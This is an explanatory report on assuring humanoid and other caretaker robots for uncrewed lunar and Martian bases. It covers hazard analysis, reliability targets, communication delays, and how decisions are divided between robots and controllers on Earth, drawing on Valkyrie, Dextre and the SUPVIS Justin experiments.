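# Assuring Autonomous Humanoid Robots on Deep-Space Missions

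## What humanoid robots are meant to do in deep space

A humanoid robot has roughly the build of a person, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Space agencies are developing such robots partly to look after bases and spacecraft while no crew is there. If a pump failed in the cooling system of an empty habitat on Mars, for example, replacing it would mean reaching the right rack, opening a panel, shutting the valves on either side of the pump, uncoupling two hoses, swapping the pump for a spare, reopening the valves and checking for leaks. The handles, latches and hose fittings suit human hands because astronauts will use them when they arrive. A robot with similar hands and reach could do the repair months earlier.

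Before launch, somebody has to decide that the robot will install the pump without wrecking the cooling system. That decision depends on assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

Evan Laske, deputy lead of the Dexterous Robotics Team at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, argued for the human shape in a podcast interview, NASA's *Valkyrie* (2023). People design buildings, cars and spacecraft to fit their own bodies, so a human-sized robot avoids some access problems. Laske cautioned that many other problems remain. A person connects an air hose without thinking, by pulling back a collar, pushing the hose in and releasing the collar, but programming a robot to do the same is still complicated. A person can also work out what to try next when a latch sticks. Adding barcodes and simpler fittings to the equipment would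 help robots and make life easier for astronauts too.

Laske's team is considering using robots to move cargo as well as make repairs. If astronauts on a two-week lunar stay had six spacewalks and needed one or two to fetch supplies, a robot that had already moved the supplies would free all six for science. In Cyprus Mail's *Humanoid robots in space the next frontier* (2023), Shaun Azimi, who leads the team, also mentioned cleaning solar panels and inspecting faulty equipment outside a spacecraft.

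### Valkyrie and Robonaut 2

NASA's best-known robot of this kind, Valkyrie (also called R5), began as a disaster robot. After the 2011 tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the US military research agency DARPA set up a contest for machines that could enter such places instead of people. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center took 15 months to design and build Valkyrie for the contest's 2013 trials, according to NASA's *R5*. *Valkyrie, NASA's New Humanoid* (Radford, 2014) traces the hip and knee drives to a NASA exoskeleton, the hand electronics to a powered glove and the battery to an earlier robot, Robonaut 2. After the trials, the team reworked the hands, ankles and sensors, and adopted walking algorithms from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC).

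Valkyrie has 44 degrees of freedom, or roughly 44 powered joints. Each arm has seven, each hand (three fingers and a thumb) another six, and the neck three. Many of the larger joints use series elastic actuators, in which the motor pushes on the joint through a spring. The spring softens knocks, and its compression shows how hard the joint is pushing, so the robot can control force as well as position. This matters when the robot has to turn a valve without snapping it or work beside a person. The head carries a laser scanner, a pair of cameras for stereo vision and an infrared projector for measuring shapes. The torso has more cameras at the front and back, and two sensors in the pelvis track the body's tilt and acceleration.

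Published figures for Valkyrie's size disagree. NASA gives 300 pounds (136 kg) and 6 feet 2 inches (1.88 m), while The Debrief's *After 10 Years of Training, NASA’s Humanoid Robot ‘Valkyrie’ Has Finally ‘Graduated’* gives 126 kg and 1.8 m. Size and weight affect the robot's balance, so when engineers run it from wall power, they can replace the battery, which lasts about an hour, with a dummy that has the same mechanical properties.

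NASA lent one Valkyrie to the University of Edinburgh in 2016. When it arrived, it could walk on flat ground and make simple movements such as holding an object. Over ten years, according to The Debrief, dozens of doctoral students and researchers improved its balance, movement planning and walking on uneven surfaces before returning it to Johnson. The researchers think the robot is unlikely ever to go into space.

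Another unit went to Woodside Energy in Perth, Western Australia, in 2023. NASA and the company want to develop remote caretaking of uncrewed and offshore energy plants, which is similar to looking after an empty base. They planned demonstrations for 2026 and 2027 that would move the software to newer hardware. Laske did not expect Valkyrie itself to work in a gas plant, calling it "a very tethered research platform". In the United States, the Johnson team and its partners tested the robot on semi-autonomous bomb disposal in a mock urban setting (University of Texas at Austin, 2019).

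Robonaut 2 was the first humanoid robot in space. A space shuttle carried its torso to the International Space Station in 2011. NASA added legs in 2014, but an electrical fault then largely halted its work. Aboard the station, it handled objects with its hands and ran its software. Laske says the flight brought some of the torso's technology to about level seven on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale. His team mostly works between levels three (first proof of concept) and six (a prototype in a realistic setting).

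### The plans in late 2026

For years the clearest use for a caretaker robot was on Gateway, a small station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon and leave empty between crew visits. NASA has since cancelled Gateway. In April 2026 it ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, one of the station's two living modules, and in August it said the company would turn HALO into three demonstration missions for a Moon Base near the lunar south pole. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) describes corrosion throughout HALO's main structure, a contract that had grown to $1.9 billion, and an estimate by NASA's inspector general that Gateway would not have operated before 2032.

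The change of plan alters the caretaker's job. A robot in orbit floats and holds on to handrails, but a robot on the Moon has weight and can fall if it has legs. It must also withstand abrasive dust and, outdoors at the south pole, temperatures from about −203 °C to 54 °C.

The moon base will still need caretaking, since it is meant to be large. *NASA lays out moon base plans with landers, buggies and drones* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the programme's executive pictures it spreading over hundreds of square miles, and that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, describes it as groundwork for an expedition to Mars. The first phase runs into 2029. In May 2026, NASA scheduled the first of three opening missions for no earlier than fall 2026, according to *NASA provides update on Moon Base rovers, landers and missions* (Space & Defense). NASA also lists "autonomous robotic systems" among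 the means of building up the base, a phrase that covers rovers and cranes as well as humanoids.

The Dexterous Robotics Team says it is working on the next generation of robots to help crews on the Moon and possibly Mars. Azimi says the aim is a "highly capable, reliable, and trustworthy" machine that makes human exploration safer without replacing the explorers (quoted in Paul, 2026, *NASA wants to send humanoid robots to the moon*). *NASA testa robôs para trabalhar ao lado de astronautas* (Franco, 2026) lists the intended work as maintenance, logistics and research. A photograph in NASA's profile of the team, *Reliable Robots* (Grimm, 2026), shows Valkyrie lifting a duffel bag while a man behind it, wearing a virtual-reality headset, apparently steers it.

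Some of the team's most relevant recent testing did not involve a humanoid. In work that NASA described in June 2026, software from the company PickNik let a robotic arm recognise a spacecraft hatch, turn the latch, grasp the handle, open the door and move cargo bags between the hatch and a bin. NASA's *Robotics* lists the test site's resident robots as an arm on a rail and a wheeled base with two arms. Tests there therefore provide evidence about the caretaker's tasks and the software for them, but not about walking or balance. NASA is looking partly to industry for humanoid bodies. It has passed on the lessons of a decade with Valkyrie to the company Apptronik, and it regards general-purpose robots "of many forms, including humanoids" as candidates for the lunar and Martian surface.

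Other countries and companies have also announced humanoids for space, but these are still plans. China's Chang'e-8 probe is to carry a robot from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) to the lunar south pole, and HKUST expects the launch around 2029. The Independent's *Humanoid robot designed for Moon mission developed by China* (2026) describes a 100-kilogram machine that will carry and install instruments. It has a humanoid upper body on four wheels and comes closer to a caretaker than anything else on the list. Another Chinese humanoid, EngineAI's PM01, is due to be a passenger on a commercial spaceflight in 2028, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robot among China’s 1st commercial space tourists* (2026).

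India's humanoid, Vyommitra, will fly on the first uncrewed flight of the Gaganyaan crew capsule in low Earth orbit, where it will monitor the cabin, issue alerts and carry out life-support operations. In August 2025 the head of the Indian space agency promised that flight for December, according to The Tribune's *1st non crew Gaganyaan mission to launch in Dec with robot Vyommitra*. The target later moved to late 2026, according to Starlust's *India’s uncrewed Gaganyaan test mission getting ready for launch in late 2026*.

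In March 2025, SpaceX founder Elon Musk said that the company's Starship rocket would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, DW reported. SpaceX has since prioritized building a city on the Moon over going to Mars, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. Starlust noted in late 2026 that Starship's fifteenth flight was only its second to reach orbit.

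### Who controls the robot, and what can go wrong

News reports often call a robot "autonomous" without saying how much it decides. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a distance. Valkyrie usually works this way. Its operator wears a headset to see through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with hand controllers. In supervised autonomy, a person sets goals and approves or stops actions, while the robot plans and carries out the movements. Someone on Earth might tell the robot to remove a pump, review the sequence it proposes and let it run. Under full autonomy, the robot would also decide whether the pump needs replacing and when to start.

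The same robot can switch between these modes. Laske's team uses teleoperation to find the best way to do a task, then encodes the method as small, reusable "behaviours", such as finding a bottle, grasping it and opening the lid. *Valkyrie Robot Capability Demonstration*, a video by Chase, Azimi and Savchenko, shows Valkyrie picking up a hand tool autonomously. This is a real skill, but it is far from full autonomy because people chose the scenario and the tool.

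The programs that produce the movements also differ. In a written controller, engineers specify the rules and equations, such as how to place the next foot given the body's speed and tilt. IHMC's walking algorithms for Valkyrie work this way. A learned policy is a control program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. It can cope with situations that nobody managed to put into equations, but an engineer cannot read through it to find the line that determines how the robot responds to a stumble. It is also exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. A policy trained in a bright laboratory on Earth may have to work on the Moon, with long black shadows, dusty camera lenses and one sixth of the gravity.

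Engineers can add safeguards to a program they do not fully trust. A runtime monitor is a small program or circuit that checks stated conditions, such as the force at the wrist, while the robot is operating. Runtime assurance adds a simpler, trusted controller that overrides the less trusted one before the robot crosses a limit.

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a defect or wrong state in a part, such as an elbow sensor that reads five degrees too high. A failure occurs when the robot does not do what it is required to do, as when it misses the hose fitting and drops the pump. Many failures start with a fault, but a robot with no faults will also fail if someone gave it the wrong valve number. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working, or to stop safely, after a stated number of faults. Designers usually provide it with spare parts and second sensors. This approach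 is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. For example, two computers on the same power supply both stop if it fails.

How much protection a fault requires depends on its time to effect, the time between the start of a fault or error and the harm it causes if nobody acts. A slow coolant leak may take hours to cause harm, while a slipping foot takes about a second. The usual response to a fault is to put the robot in a safe state, in which it can wait without causing or suffering harm. A wheeled rover can often reach a safe state by stopping. A humanoid on two legs needs power and working control even to stand, so switching it off in mid-step makes it fall.

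Engineers answer these questions in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Three facts make that argument hard to complete for a humanoid robot in deep space.

An operator on Earth could not react in time to stop a robot on the Moon or Mars from falling. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes just as long. A robot that trips in a laboratory hits the floor in about a second. In lunar gravity the fall would take two or three seconds, which is about as long as the signal's round trip, even before counting the operator's reaction time.

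Repair may be impossible. Valkyrie's arms and legs come off at quick disconnects, which makes it easy for a technician to service, but an empty base has no technician. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about every two years and the trip takes about six months, so a spare part that just missed a launch would arrive about two and a half years later, and somebody or something would still have to fit it.

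The robot also works around equipment that keeps people alive. Even if the habitat is empty during the repair, the next crew will depend on its air, cooling and seals. If a robot as heavy as Valkyrie falls against a coolant line, it can do more damage than the failed pump it came to replace.

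## Choosing the tasks, the body and the reliability target

Engineers start work on a caretaker robot by listing the jobs it might do while the base is empty. For each job, they ask what happens if the robot does it wrongly, stops halfway or does not do it at all.

| Task | Robot does it wrongly | Robot stops halfway | Robot does not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Controllers on Earth act on a false reading | The robot blocks a passage | A leak goes unnoticed |
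| Moving cargo | A bag hits a pipe | A bag blocks a hatch | Astronauts spend a spacewalk fetching the cargo |
| Operating a valve | Coolant stops flowing, or the valve breaks | The valve sits half open | A leak keeps draining the loop |
| Replacing a unit | The spare or its connector breaks | Neither the old unit nor the new one works | The base runs on its backup, if it has one |
| Emergency repair | The damage spreads | The damage continues, with a robot in the way | The next crew may have no base to use |

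A robot that stops in a habitat can cause harm, whereas a factory robot is usually safe once it stops. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) considers a ship that waits empty in Mars orbit while its crew is on the surface. Its examples include a robot that fails inside a hatch and one that fails while pressing too hard on a delicate part. If one module leaked while a robot was stuck in the hatch, the door could not close and the neighbouring module would lose its air too.

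Engineers need to separate harm to the habitat from loss of the robot. A broken coolant line may leave the base unusable. Losing a robot is expensive, but it is serious only when it takes away a service that nothing else can provide. A crew can swap a failed electronics box by hand, for example, but with nobody aboard only the robot can do it, so Badger rates some robots as more critical after the crew leaves. Planners can also create this dependence by storing spare parts outside the pressurised hull, where only the robot can reach them.

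It may therefore be better not to give the robot a particular job. A motor could turn the valve, or a second pump could be installed beside the first, ready for use. Motors and installed spares add mass, and the motors need backups, so Badger recommends comparing both options with using a robot before settling the spacecraft's design.

The time available to respond also limits the list of tasks. From experience with the International Space Station, the same study estimates that a problem needing a robot's hands takes about a day to become critical if nobody intervenes. Fires and hull breaches become critical in seconds. The study calls for designs that extend that time to hours, through automatic responses or a less vulnerable spacecraft. Without the extra time, a robot that needs several minutes to cross the base would arrive too late to be the first defence against fire, though it may still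 help with the repairs.

### Ranking the hazards

Analysts organize these dangers in a hazard analysis. For each one, they record the possible causes, the severity of the outcome and its likelihood. They then add the measures that should prevent it and the checks that will show whether those measures work.

A robot might break a coolant line if its wrist pushes too hard on a valve or if it trips and falls against the pipe. If the base has only one cooling loop, the outcome is catastrophic. With two separate loops, it is serious but survivable, so the hazard ranks lower even though the robot is the same. For a robot that has never flown, the likelihoods are mostly guesses, so the ranking depends largely on severity. According to Badger, NASA judged several of Robonaut 2's hazards on the station to be critical or catastrophic, and those ratings determined how much fault tolerance the robot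 needed.

Long, Long and colleagues (2018) tried to quantify some of the risks before the robot moved. They used a simulated Valkyrie and had nuclear clean-up in mind. They started from the usual definition of risk, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause, and built scores for two kinds of accident.

The collision score rises as any part of the robot nears an obstacle. If *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle and *D* is a chosen safety margin, the risk at that moment is (1 − *d*/*D*)^*b*, where *b* sets how steeply it rises. With a margin of 10 cm and *b* = 2, passing 5 cm from a shelf scores 0.25 and passing 1 cm away scores 0.81. The score for the whole movement combines the closest approach with the time spent near obstacles, because a long movement at moderate distance can be as risky as a brief near miss.

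A robot standing still stays upright while its centre of mass is above the area bounded by its feet. The robot only estimates this position, so the true position may be outside the area even when the estimate is inside. The fall score therefore gets worse as the estimate nears the edge.

The simulated robot had to move a book from one side of a stack to the other. It could use either hand alone, or pick the book up with its left hand and pass it to its right. Long and colleagues ran the simulation ten times, varying the positions of the book and the obstacles.

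| Plan | Collision score | Runs with a collision | Fall score | Runs with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand only | 5.9 | 4 of 10 | 7.9 | 2 of 10 |
| Right hand only | 5.4 | 2 of 10 | 7.0 | 3 of 10 |
| Left hand, then right | 3.0 | 0 of 10 | 5.0 | 0 of 10 |

The safest plan had an extra step. The robot pulled the book away from the stack before passing it across, and the robot's weight stayed near the middle of its feet. An engineer trying to minimize the number of steps might well have chosen a one-handed plan.

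The scores identified the best plan but ranked the other two in the wrong order for falls. The right hand had the lower fall score but one more fall. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from that difference or from the perfect record. A plan that failed one time in ten would still complete ten runs without a failure about a third of the time. The scores also left out the chance of dropping the book, which the handover might increase.

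The method also did not work out how much damage an accident would do. The planner gave falls more weight than collisions. Long and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect a robot to judge the severity of everything that could go wrong around nuclear material, and proposed sending the likelihoods to a human operator. That arrangement would suit a distant base, because the robot could stand still while someone on Earth compared the plans.

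### Legs, wheels or a special-purpose arm

Many of the falls in a hazard analysis are included because the robot has legs. The main reason to accept that risk is that a humanoid fits equipment made for people. Laske told NASA's podcast that a humanoid can also be easier to steer, because operators already understand how a human body should move. One robot that can do many jobs might also save the mass of several specialised machines.

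But a humanoid has many parts that can fail, especially in its hands. Hands are becoming cheaper. Laske's team fitted Valkyrie with a commercial prosthetic hand that cost about a tenth as much as the parts for one of the robot's own hands. A lower price makes it easier to carry spares, but a prosthesis made for Earth still has to survive dust and, outdoors, a vacuum.

The case for the humanoid is also weaker for a base that has not been built yet. The robots at Fukushima had to cope with the plant as it was, but designers can give a lunar habitat regular footholds and tools that a robot need not reposition in its fingers, as well as barcodes and simpler fittings. Badger argues that robots can work in a human environment but are "vastly more successful and robust" in one adapted to them. Defenders of the humanoid can reply that designers adapt a habitat only to the jobs they foresee, and that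 general-purpose hands matter most for unexpected repairs. However, a human shape does not help the robot work out what to do in those repairs.

Dextre shows how much a special-purpose machine can do. It is a two-armed Canadian robot that works outside the International Space Station, often on the end of the station's large arm, Canadarm2. *Space Station's Robot Mechanic Makes Out-of-This-World Repair* reports that the $200 million robot replaced a circuit-breaker box in 2011, a job that had previously required spacewalking astronauts.

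On 29 April 2019, one of the four main units that distribute the station's power failed, cutting the supply by nearly 25%. Three days later, controllers in Houston carried out a harder repair, using Canadarm2 and Dextre to replace the failed unit with a spare. NASA's *Robotics Work Successful, Station Returned to Full Power* (2019) records that the new unit passed its checks and full power returned. Replacing a unit of this type in 2012 took astronauts two spacewalks, according to Spaceflight101's *ISS Robots successfully Replace critical Power Switching Unit outside Space Station*.

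Dextre had several advantages. The power unit was a box made to come out in one piece. A robot had replaced such a unit once before, and a robotics officer quoted in NASA's *How Mission Control Used Robotics to Successfully Restore Full Power* (2019) said earlier replacements had let the team review the arm positions and the force needed to pull the box free. People on Earth directed the work. The crew, which an empty base would lack, also helped from inside by fitting temporary cables that rerouted power to experiments and equipment.

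The failure had also cut the backup power to Canadarm2, one of the two robots making the repair. The arm needed that backup restored before it could catch a cargo spacecraft due a few days later. A caretaker robot that charges from the base's only power system would also depend on the system it had to repair, so a power failure could disable both the base and the robot.

Recent assessments of robots like Dextre are similarly mixed. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (2026) describes robotic work outside space stations as mature for structured tasks but finds that unexpected situations generally still need people. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds that robotic servicing missions have been proven only over limited numbers of operations. They have not demonstrated hundreds of operations a year at high availability,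 or the repair of a disabled maintenance robot.

Other bodies avoid some of the humanoid's problems. A wheeled robot with two arms can switch off without falling over, though it can still tip if it leans too far with a heavy load. It needs flat floors and low thresholds, which the designers of a new base can provide. For work outdoors, NASA (2026) expects rovers to play a crucial role in the early development of its Moon Base.

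Climbing robots suit orbit best; on the Moon, one could fall if it lost its grip. The European Space Agency funded a multi-armed robot that can move around a station and use two arms together on one job. Canadarm2 can do two-armed work only with Dextre attached, as *Design and Validation of a Multi-Arm Relocatable Manipulator for Space Applications* (2023) points out.

A mission could also divide the work among several robots. *Design of a Modular Mobile Inspection and Maintenance Robot* (Wang, Post and Deremetz, 2025) describes a module for use in an orbital warehouse. The module carries inspection sensors, as well as a gripper and a torque wrench for a separate arm to use. Badger expects that an empty spacecraft may need more than one kind of robot. If one of several simple robots fails, another can take over its work, but together they may weigh too much to send.

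Inside a lunar base, a wheeled or rail-mounted body with two arms and capable hands looks like a better starting point than a legged one. It keeps the reach and hands that give a humanoid most of its advantage, but does not depend on legs to stay upright. Legs are worth their risk only if important jobs lie beyond steps, ladders or rough ground that the designers cannot remove.

### How many errors the mission can allow

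Engineers need a numerical target to decide whether any of these bodies is reliable enough. Suppose a base stands empty for 300 days and its robot does 10 tasks a day, or 3,000 tasks in all. The ten tasks are an assumption, but 300 days is close to earlier plans for Gateway, a station NASA has since cancelled. In *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Badger, Strawser and Claunch expected Gateway to be empty for 11 months a year, and for up to three years at a time.

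Suppose also that the people responsible want a 99% chance of getting through those 300 days without a catastrophic error, defined as an error that leaves the base unusable for the next crew. If every task carries the same independent chance *p* of such an error, the chance of avoiding one throughout is (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting this to 0.99 gives *p* as about 3.4 in a million, or one catastrophic error in roughly 300,000 tasks. Engineers would need hundreds of thousands of error-free trials to demonstrate that rate by testing alone.

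The choice of 99% is a judgement about acceptable loss, and it may be too lenient. A base that took this 1% risk every year for ten years would have nearly a 10% chance of a catastrophe. If the base stood empty for three years, the robot would do about 11,000 tasks, and meeting the same 99% target would lower the limit to about 0.9 catastrophic errors per million tasks.

Published success rates for learned robot control are in a different range. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. With a companion model tracking the workflow, it ran Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order needed on the line, with 96% success. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, according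 to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

At 96% success per task, a caretaker would fail about 120 of its 3,000 tasks, or nearly three a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of the failures. If the robot misses a hose fitting and withdraws its hand, someone on Earth can study the pictures and order another attempt. If second attempts also succeeded 96% of the time, only about five of the 120 tasks would remain undone. More would probably remain in practice, because the robot often faces the same problem on the second attempt, such as a stuck latch.

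Robots cannot retry after a catastrophic error. If one in a hundred failed tasks wrecked the base, the chance of losing it during the 300 days would be about 70%. To meet the 99% target with 120 failures, no more than about one failure in 12,000 could be catastrophic. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would relax that limit to about one failure in 300.

Recoverable failures and catastrophic errors therefore need separate targets. The limit on recoverable failures depends on the controllers' time, wear on the robot and how long the base can wait for a job, while the limit on catastrophic errors depends on the acceptable risk of losing the base. Engineers can reduce catastrophic errors without making the robot more skilful, for example by limiting the force in its wrists or putting a guard over a fragile pipe.

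The calculation wrongly assumes that all tasks are equally risky. Even a single model's success rate varies widely by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. At those rates, a caretaker robot that did the three jobs equally often would fail about 800 times in 3,000 tasks.

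The tasks also differ in how much harm they could do. Perhaps only 30 of the 3,000, such as opening the main coolant loop, could wreck the base if done wrong. If the rest really were harmless, each of those 30 could carry a risk of about one in 3,000 and the mission would still meet its target. Engineers could concentrate their checks on the 30, and mission planners could cut the risk further by leaving some of them to the crew.

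What counts as a task also matters. Picking up a bracket is closer to one step of a pump replacement than to the whole job. If the replacement has ten steps and each succeeds 96% of the time, the robot completes the job without a failed step only about 66% of the time.

Walking between tasks also carries risk. Suppose a legged caretaker takes 100 steps for each task, or 300,000 steps in all, and one fall in a hundred breaks something essential to the base. An average of one fall per mission would then use up the entire 1% allowance, leaving nothing for mistakes with valves, pumps or cargo. A wheeled robot would avoid this risk but face others as it moved between tasks.

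The independence assumption fails because one cause can spoil many tasks. Dust on a camera or a bad software update carries over to the next task, and worn joints make later tasks riskier than earlier ones. The 120 failures might therefore come as 12 consecutive days on which the robot fails every task. The mission's success rate would still be 96%, the same as if the robot had failed once every two or three days. The base would need enough backups to survive those 12 days without the robot, including a way to handle a coolant leak that started on the first day.

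## Dividing decisions between the robot and people on Earth

People on Earth can correct many of a caretaker robot's recoverable failures if they learn of a problem and respond before it does harm. The robot's report has to reach Earth and the reply has to travel back, which takes at least 2.6 seconds for the Moon and 6 to 44 minutes for Mars, depending on the positions of Earth and Mars in their orbits.

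The network can add more delay than the distance does. The International Space Station orbits about 400 kilometres up, which a radio signal covers in just over a millisecond. But when astronauts there commanded robots in Germany, the round trip took about 0.8 seconds because the signals passed through relay satellites, a ground station in the United States and the Internet. Lii, Riecke and colleagues (2018), in *The Robot as an Avatar or Co-worker?*, compared this route with a direct radio link, which cut the delay to 20–30 milliseconds. The direct link worked only while the station was above the horizon, about 10 minutes in each 90-minute orbit.

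Robots on other worlds also lose contact with Earth at times. Mars rovers send most of their data through orbiters that pass overhead for several minutes at a time, a few times a day. Near the lunar south pole, Earth stays close to the horizon and can drop out of sight for about two weeks of each month, so a base there may need relay satellites. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. The Sun's charged gas can then garble radio signals, and a garbled command could be dangerous, so NASA stops commanding its Mars spacecraft for roughly two weeks. During that time, the spacecraft either wait or do simple tasks using commands that engineers sent beforehand.

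Even when the link is up, it carries limited data. The Curiosity rover's direct link to Earth carries at most about 32 kilobits per second, so a one-megabyte photograph takes about four minutes to send. Through an orbiter, the rate can reach about 2 megabits per second. A ten-minute pass at that rate would return 150 megabytes, or about five minutes of the data stream that astronauts used to command robots from the station.

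### Why operators move and wait

An operator who controls a robot over a delayed link sees where its hand was when the image was sent. If the operator keeps moving, the hand overshoots, and the correction arrives late and overshoots too. The practical solution is to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make the next one.

Suppose that fitting a hose takes ten such corrections and the operator looks at each picture for five seconds. With no delay, the job takes 50 seconds. On the Moon it takes about 76 seconds, which is tolerable. On Mars it takes from one hour to more than seven, even with a continuous link. If the robot received new commands once a day, as Mars rovers often do, the ten corrections would take ten days.

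The delay is more dangerous when the robot is touching something. A hand moving at 5 centimetres per second travels 13 centimetres in the 2.6 seconds a signal takes to make the round trip between Earth and the Moon. If a fitting blocks the hand, and the arm pushes 10 newtons harder for every centimetre the hand falls behind its commanded position, the force reaches 130 newtons before the operator can stop the arm. That is about the weight of 13 kilograms on Earth, enough to damage a small connector.

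A force-feedback joystick lets the operator feel the contact, but this feedback also arrives late. The operator feels a push and backs off, the robot backs off later, the push fades later still, and the operator presses forward again. These swings can grow until the arm hammers on the fitting. Engineers prevent this with a controller that tracks the energy passing through the joystick and damps the movement whenever more energy comes out than the operator put in.

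The damping keeps the arm stable but makes the operator's sense of touch less clear. Lii and colleagues reported that contact was crisp at delays of 20–30 milliseconds and less so at longer ones. Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues (2019), in *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, gave one second as the limit for this style of control. Leidner (2023), in slides on later experiments, described direct control with a three-second delay as difficult and mentally demanding. The delay between Earth and the Moon is close to that, so an operator on Earth might manage an occasional delicate job by direct control, but not a day's work. Even with almost no delay, some astronauts found direct control tiring, and Lii and colleagues put the useful working time at 20–30 minutes.

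On a Mars mission, the robot has to control its own contact forces. A person on Earth can choose the fitting and set the maximum force, but the robot has to sense the resistance and stop pushing.

### Who has to respond

By the same reasoning, the robot must respond alone if the time to effect is shorter than the signal time plus the human decision time. The signal time here is the full round trip, including any wait for a relay satellite. The decision time starts when the report reaches Earth and ends when somebody sends a command.

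The four problems in the table illustrate the rule. The times to effect and decision times are assumptions, except for the duration of the falls, which follows from gravity.

| Problem | Time to effect | Human decision time | On the Moon | On Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot starts to fall | 2–3 seconds on the Moon, under 2 on Mars | 1 second | Answer takes 3.6 seconds: robot responds | Answer takes over 6 minutes: robot responds |
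| Its battery overheats | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Answer takes 5 minutes: Earth can respond | Answer takes 11–49 minutes: robot responds |
| The habitat leaks air slowly | 24 hours | 3 hours | Answer takes 3 hours: Earth can respond | Answer takes 3–4 hours plus the wait for a relay: Earth can usually respond |
| A repair does not match the drawings | 30 days, with a backup running | 2 days | Answer takes 2 days: Earth decides | Answer takes 2 days, or 16 with a blackout: Earth decides |

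The same division of decisions works on the Moon and in deep space for a fall and for most problems with balance or grip. A hot battery is different because a controller on Earth could disconnect it in time if the robot were on the Moon, but only if somebody was watching at every hour and the link never dropped. Disconnecting the battery does little harm if the alarm is false, so the robot should do it itself on the Moon as well, provided it can first reach a position where losing power will not make it fall.

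Whether controllers on Earth can handle the air leak depends on when it happens. For most of the year, they could study the pressure readings from Mars and tell the robot which panel to open. During the two-week blackout, they could not respond in time to a leak that becomes serious in a day. The base would have to close a door or isolate the module automatically, or the robot would need advance permission to do so. Mission planners therefore have to apply the rule to the longest gap in contact as well as to the ordinary signal delay.

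People on Earth are best suited to decide how to handle an ambiguous repair. Suppose the robot opens the panel and finds three hoses where the drawing shows two. Engineers may need two days to find out who added the third hose and why, and they have that time if a backup pump is running.

Without the backup, the same problem might have to be solved in a day. Under the rule, the robot would then have to act alone during a blackout, whether or not it was competent to do so. If the robot cannot tell the hoses apart, the mission needs a simpler response, such as shutting down the loop, or a design that gives people more time to decide.

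The time to effect can also change in the middle of a job. Before the robot uncouples a hose, the pump replacement can wait for weeks, but once the hose is off, a slightly open valve may drain the coolant loop in minutes. Controllers should therefore check evidence that the valves are shut and approve the uncoupling before it begins, and the robot should already have a planned response to a coolant leak.

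### Astronauts commanding robots from orbit

Most of the evidence about supervising a humanoid across space comes from experiments in which astronauts on the space station commanded robots on Earth with a delay of about 0.8 seconds. The delay when commanding a robot on Mars from Earth is 450 to 3,300 times as long, so these experiments are better evidence about how to share work with a robot than about how to handle long delays.

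A 2009 experiment by the Canadian Space Agency came closest to the way people command Mars rovers. According to Schmaus and colleagues, an astronaut received data files from a rover, looked for warm spots in the terrain, wrote a sequence of commands and sent it as a file. The astronaut could not intervene after that, so the rover's own software had to keep it safe. The rover completed six sequences in three hours.

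In 2013, three astronauts used NASA's K10 rover to survey a site in California, set out parts of a mock radio telescope and inspect the result. The rover avoided hazards itself, so the astronauts could plan instead of steering, though they could also follow its progress and step in. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that the rover was busy more than half the time and that every crew intervention succeeded.

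The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency (ESA) then tried supervised autonomy with a humanoid, Rollin' Justin. It has two arms, two four-fingered hands and a wheeled base, so it does not have to balance. In the SUPVIS Justin experiment, five astronauts commanded the robot in three four-hour sessions in 2017 and 2018. The robot worked in a laboratory in Germany that simulated a solar farm on Mars.

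Justin's software stores each object's description together with the actions the robot can perform on it. The entry for a solar panel, for instance, might include wiping it. One part of each action lists what must be true before it and what will be true afterwards, and the other contains the movements. The robot compares these entries with its current picture of the room and lists the actions that seem possible. Staff at a control centre remove those that are irrelevant to the job.

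The astronaut sees the robot's camera view on a tablet, taps an object and chooses from a short list. Justin then plans the movements. If it cannot find a way to reach the panel with one grasp, it tries another grasp or a different order of steps.

The tasks grew harder from session to session. In the first, three astronauts had Justin inspect equipment, read out data and restart a system. In the second, Scott Tingle had it turn and clean solar panels. The third added fetching and installing a component. Lii and colleagues report that the astronauts completed every run of all six task scenarios, including one run by a crew member who had no previous knowledge of the system and learned it on the spot from a colleague.

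The astronauts found the system easy to use, but some of the short command names confused them. According to Schmaus and colleagues, the first four astronauts all asked for more choice over how much to delegate to the robot. They wanted broader commands that combined several actions, and finer ones, such as opening the hand, for situations the robot could not solve.

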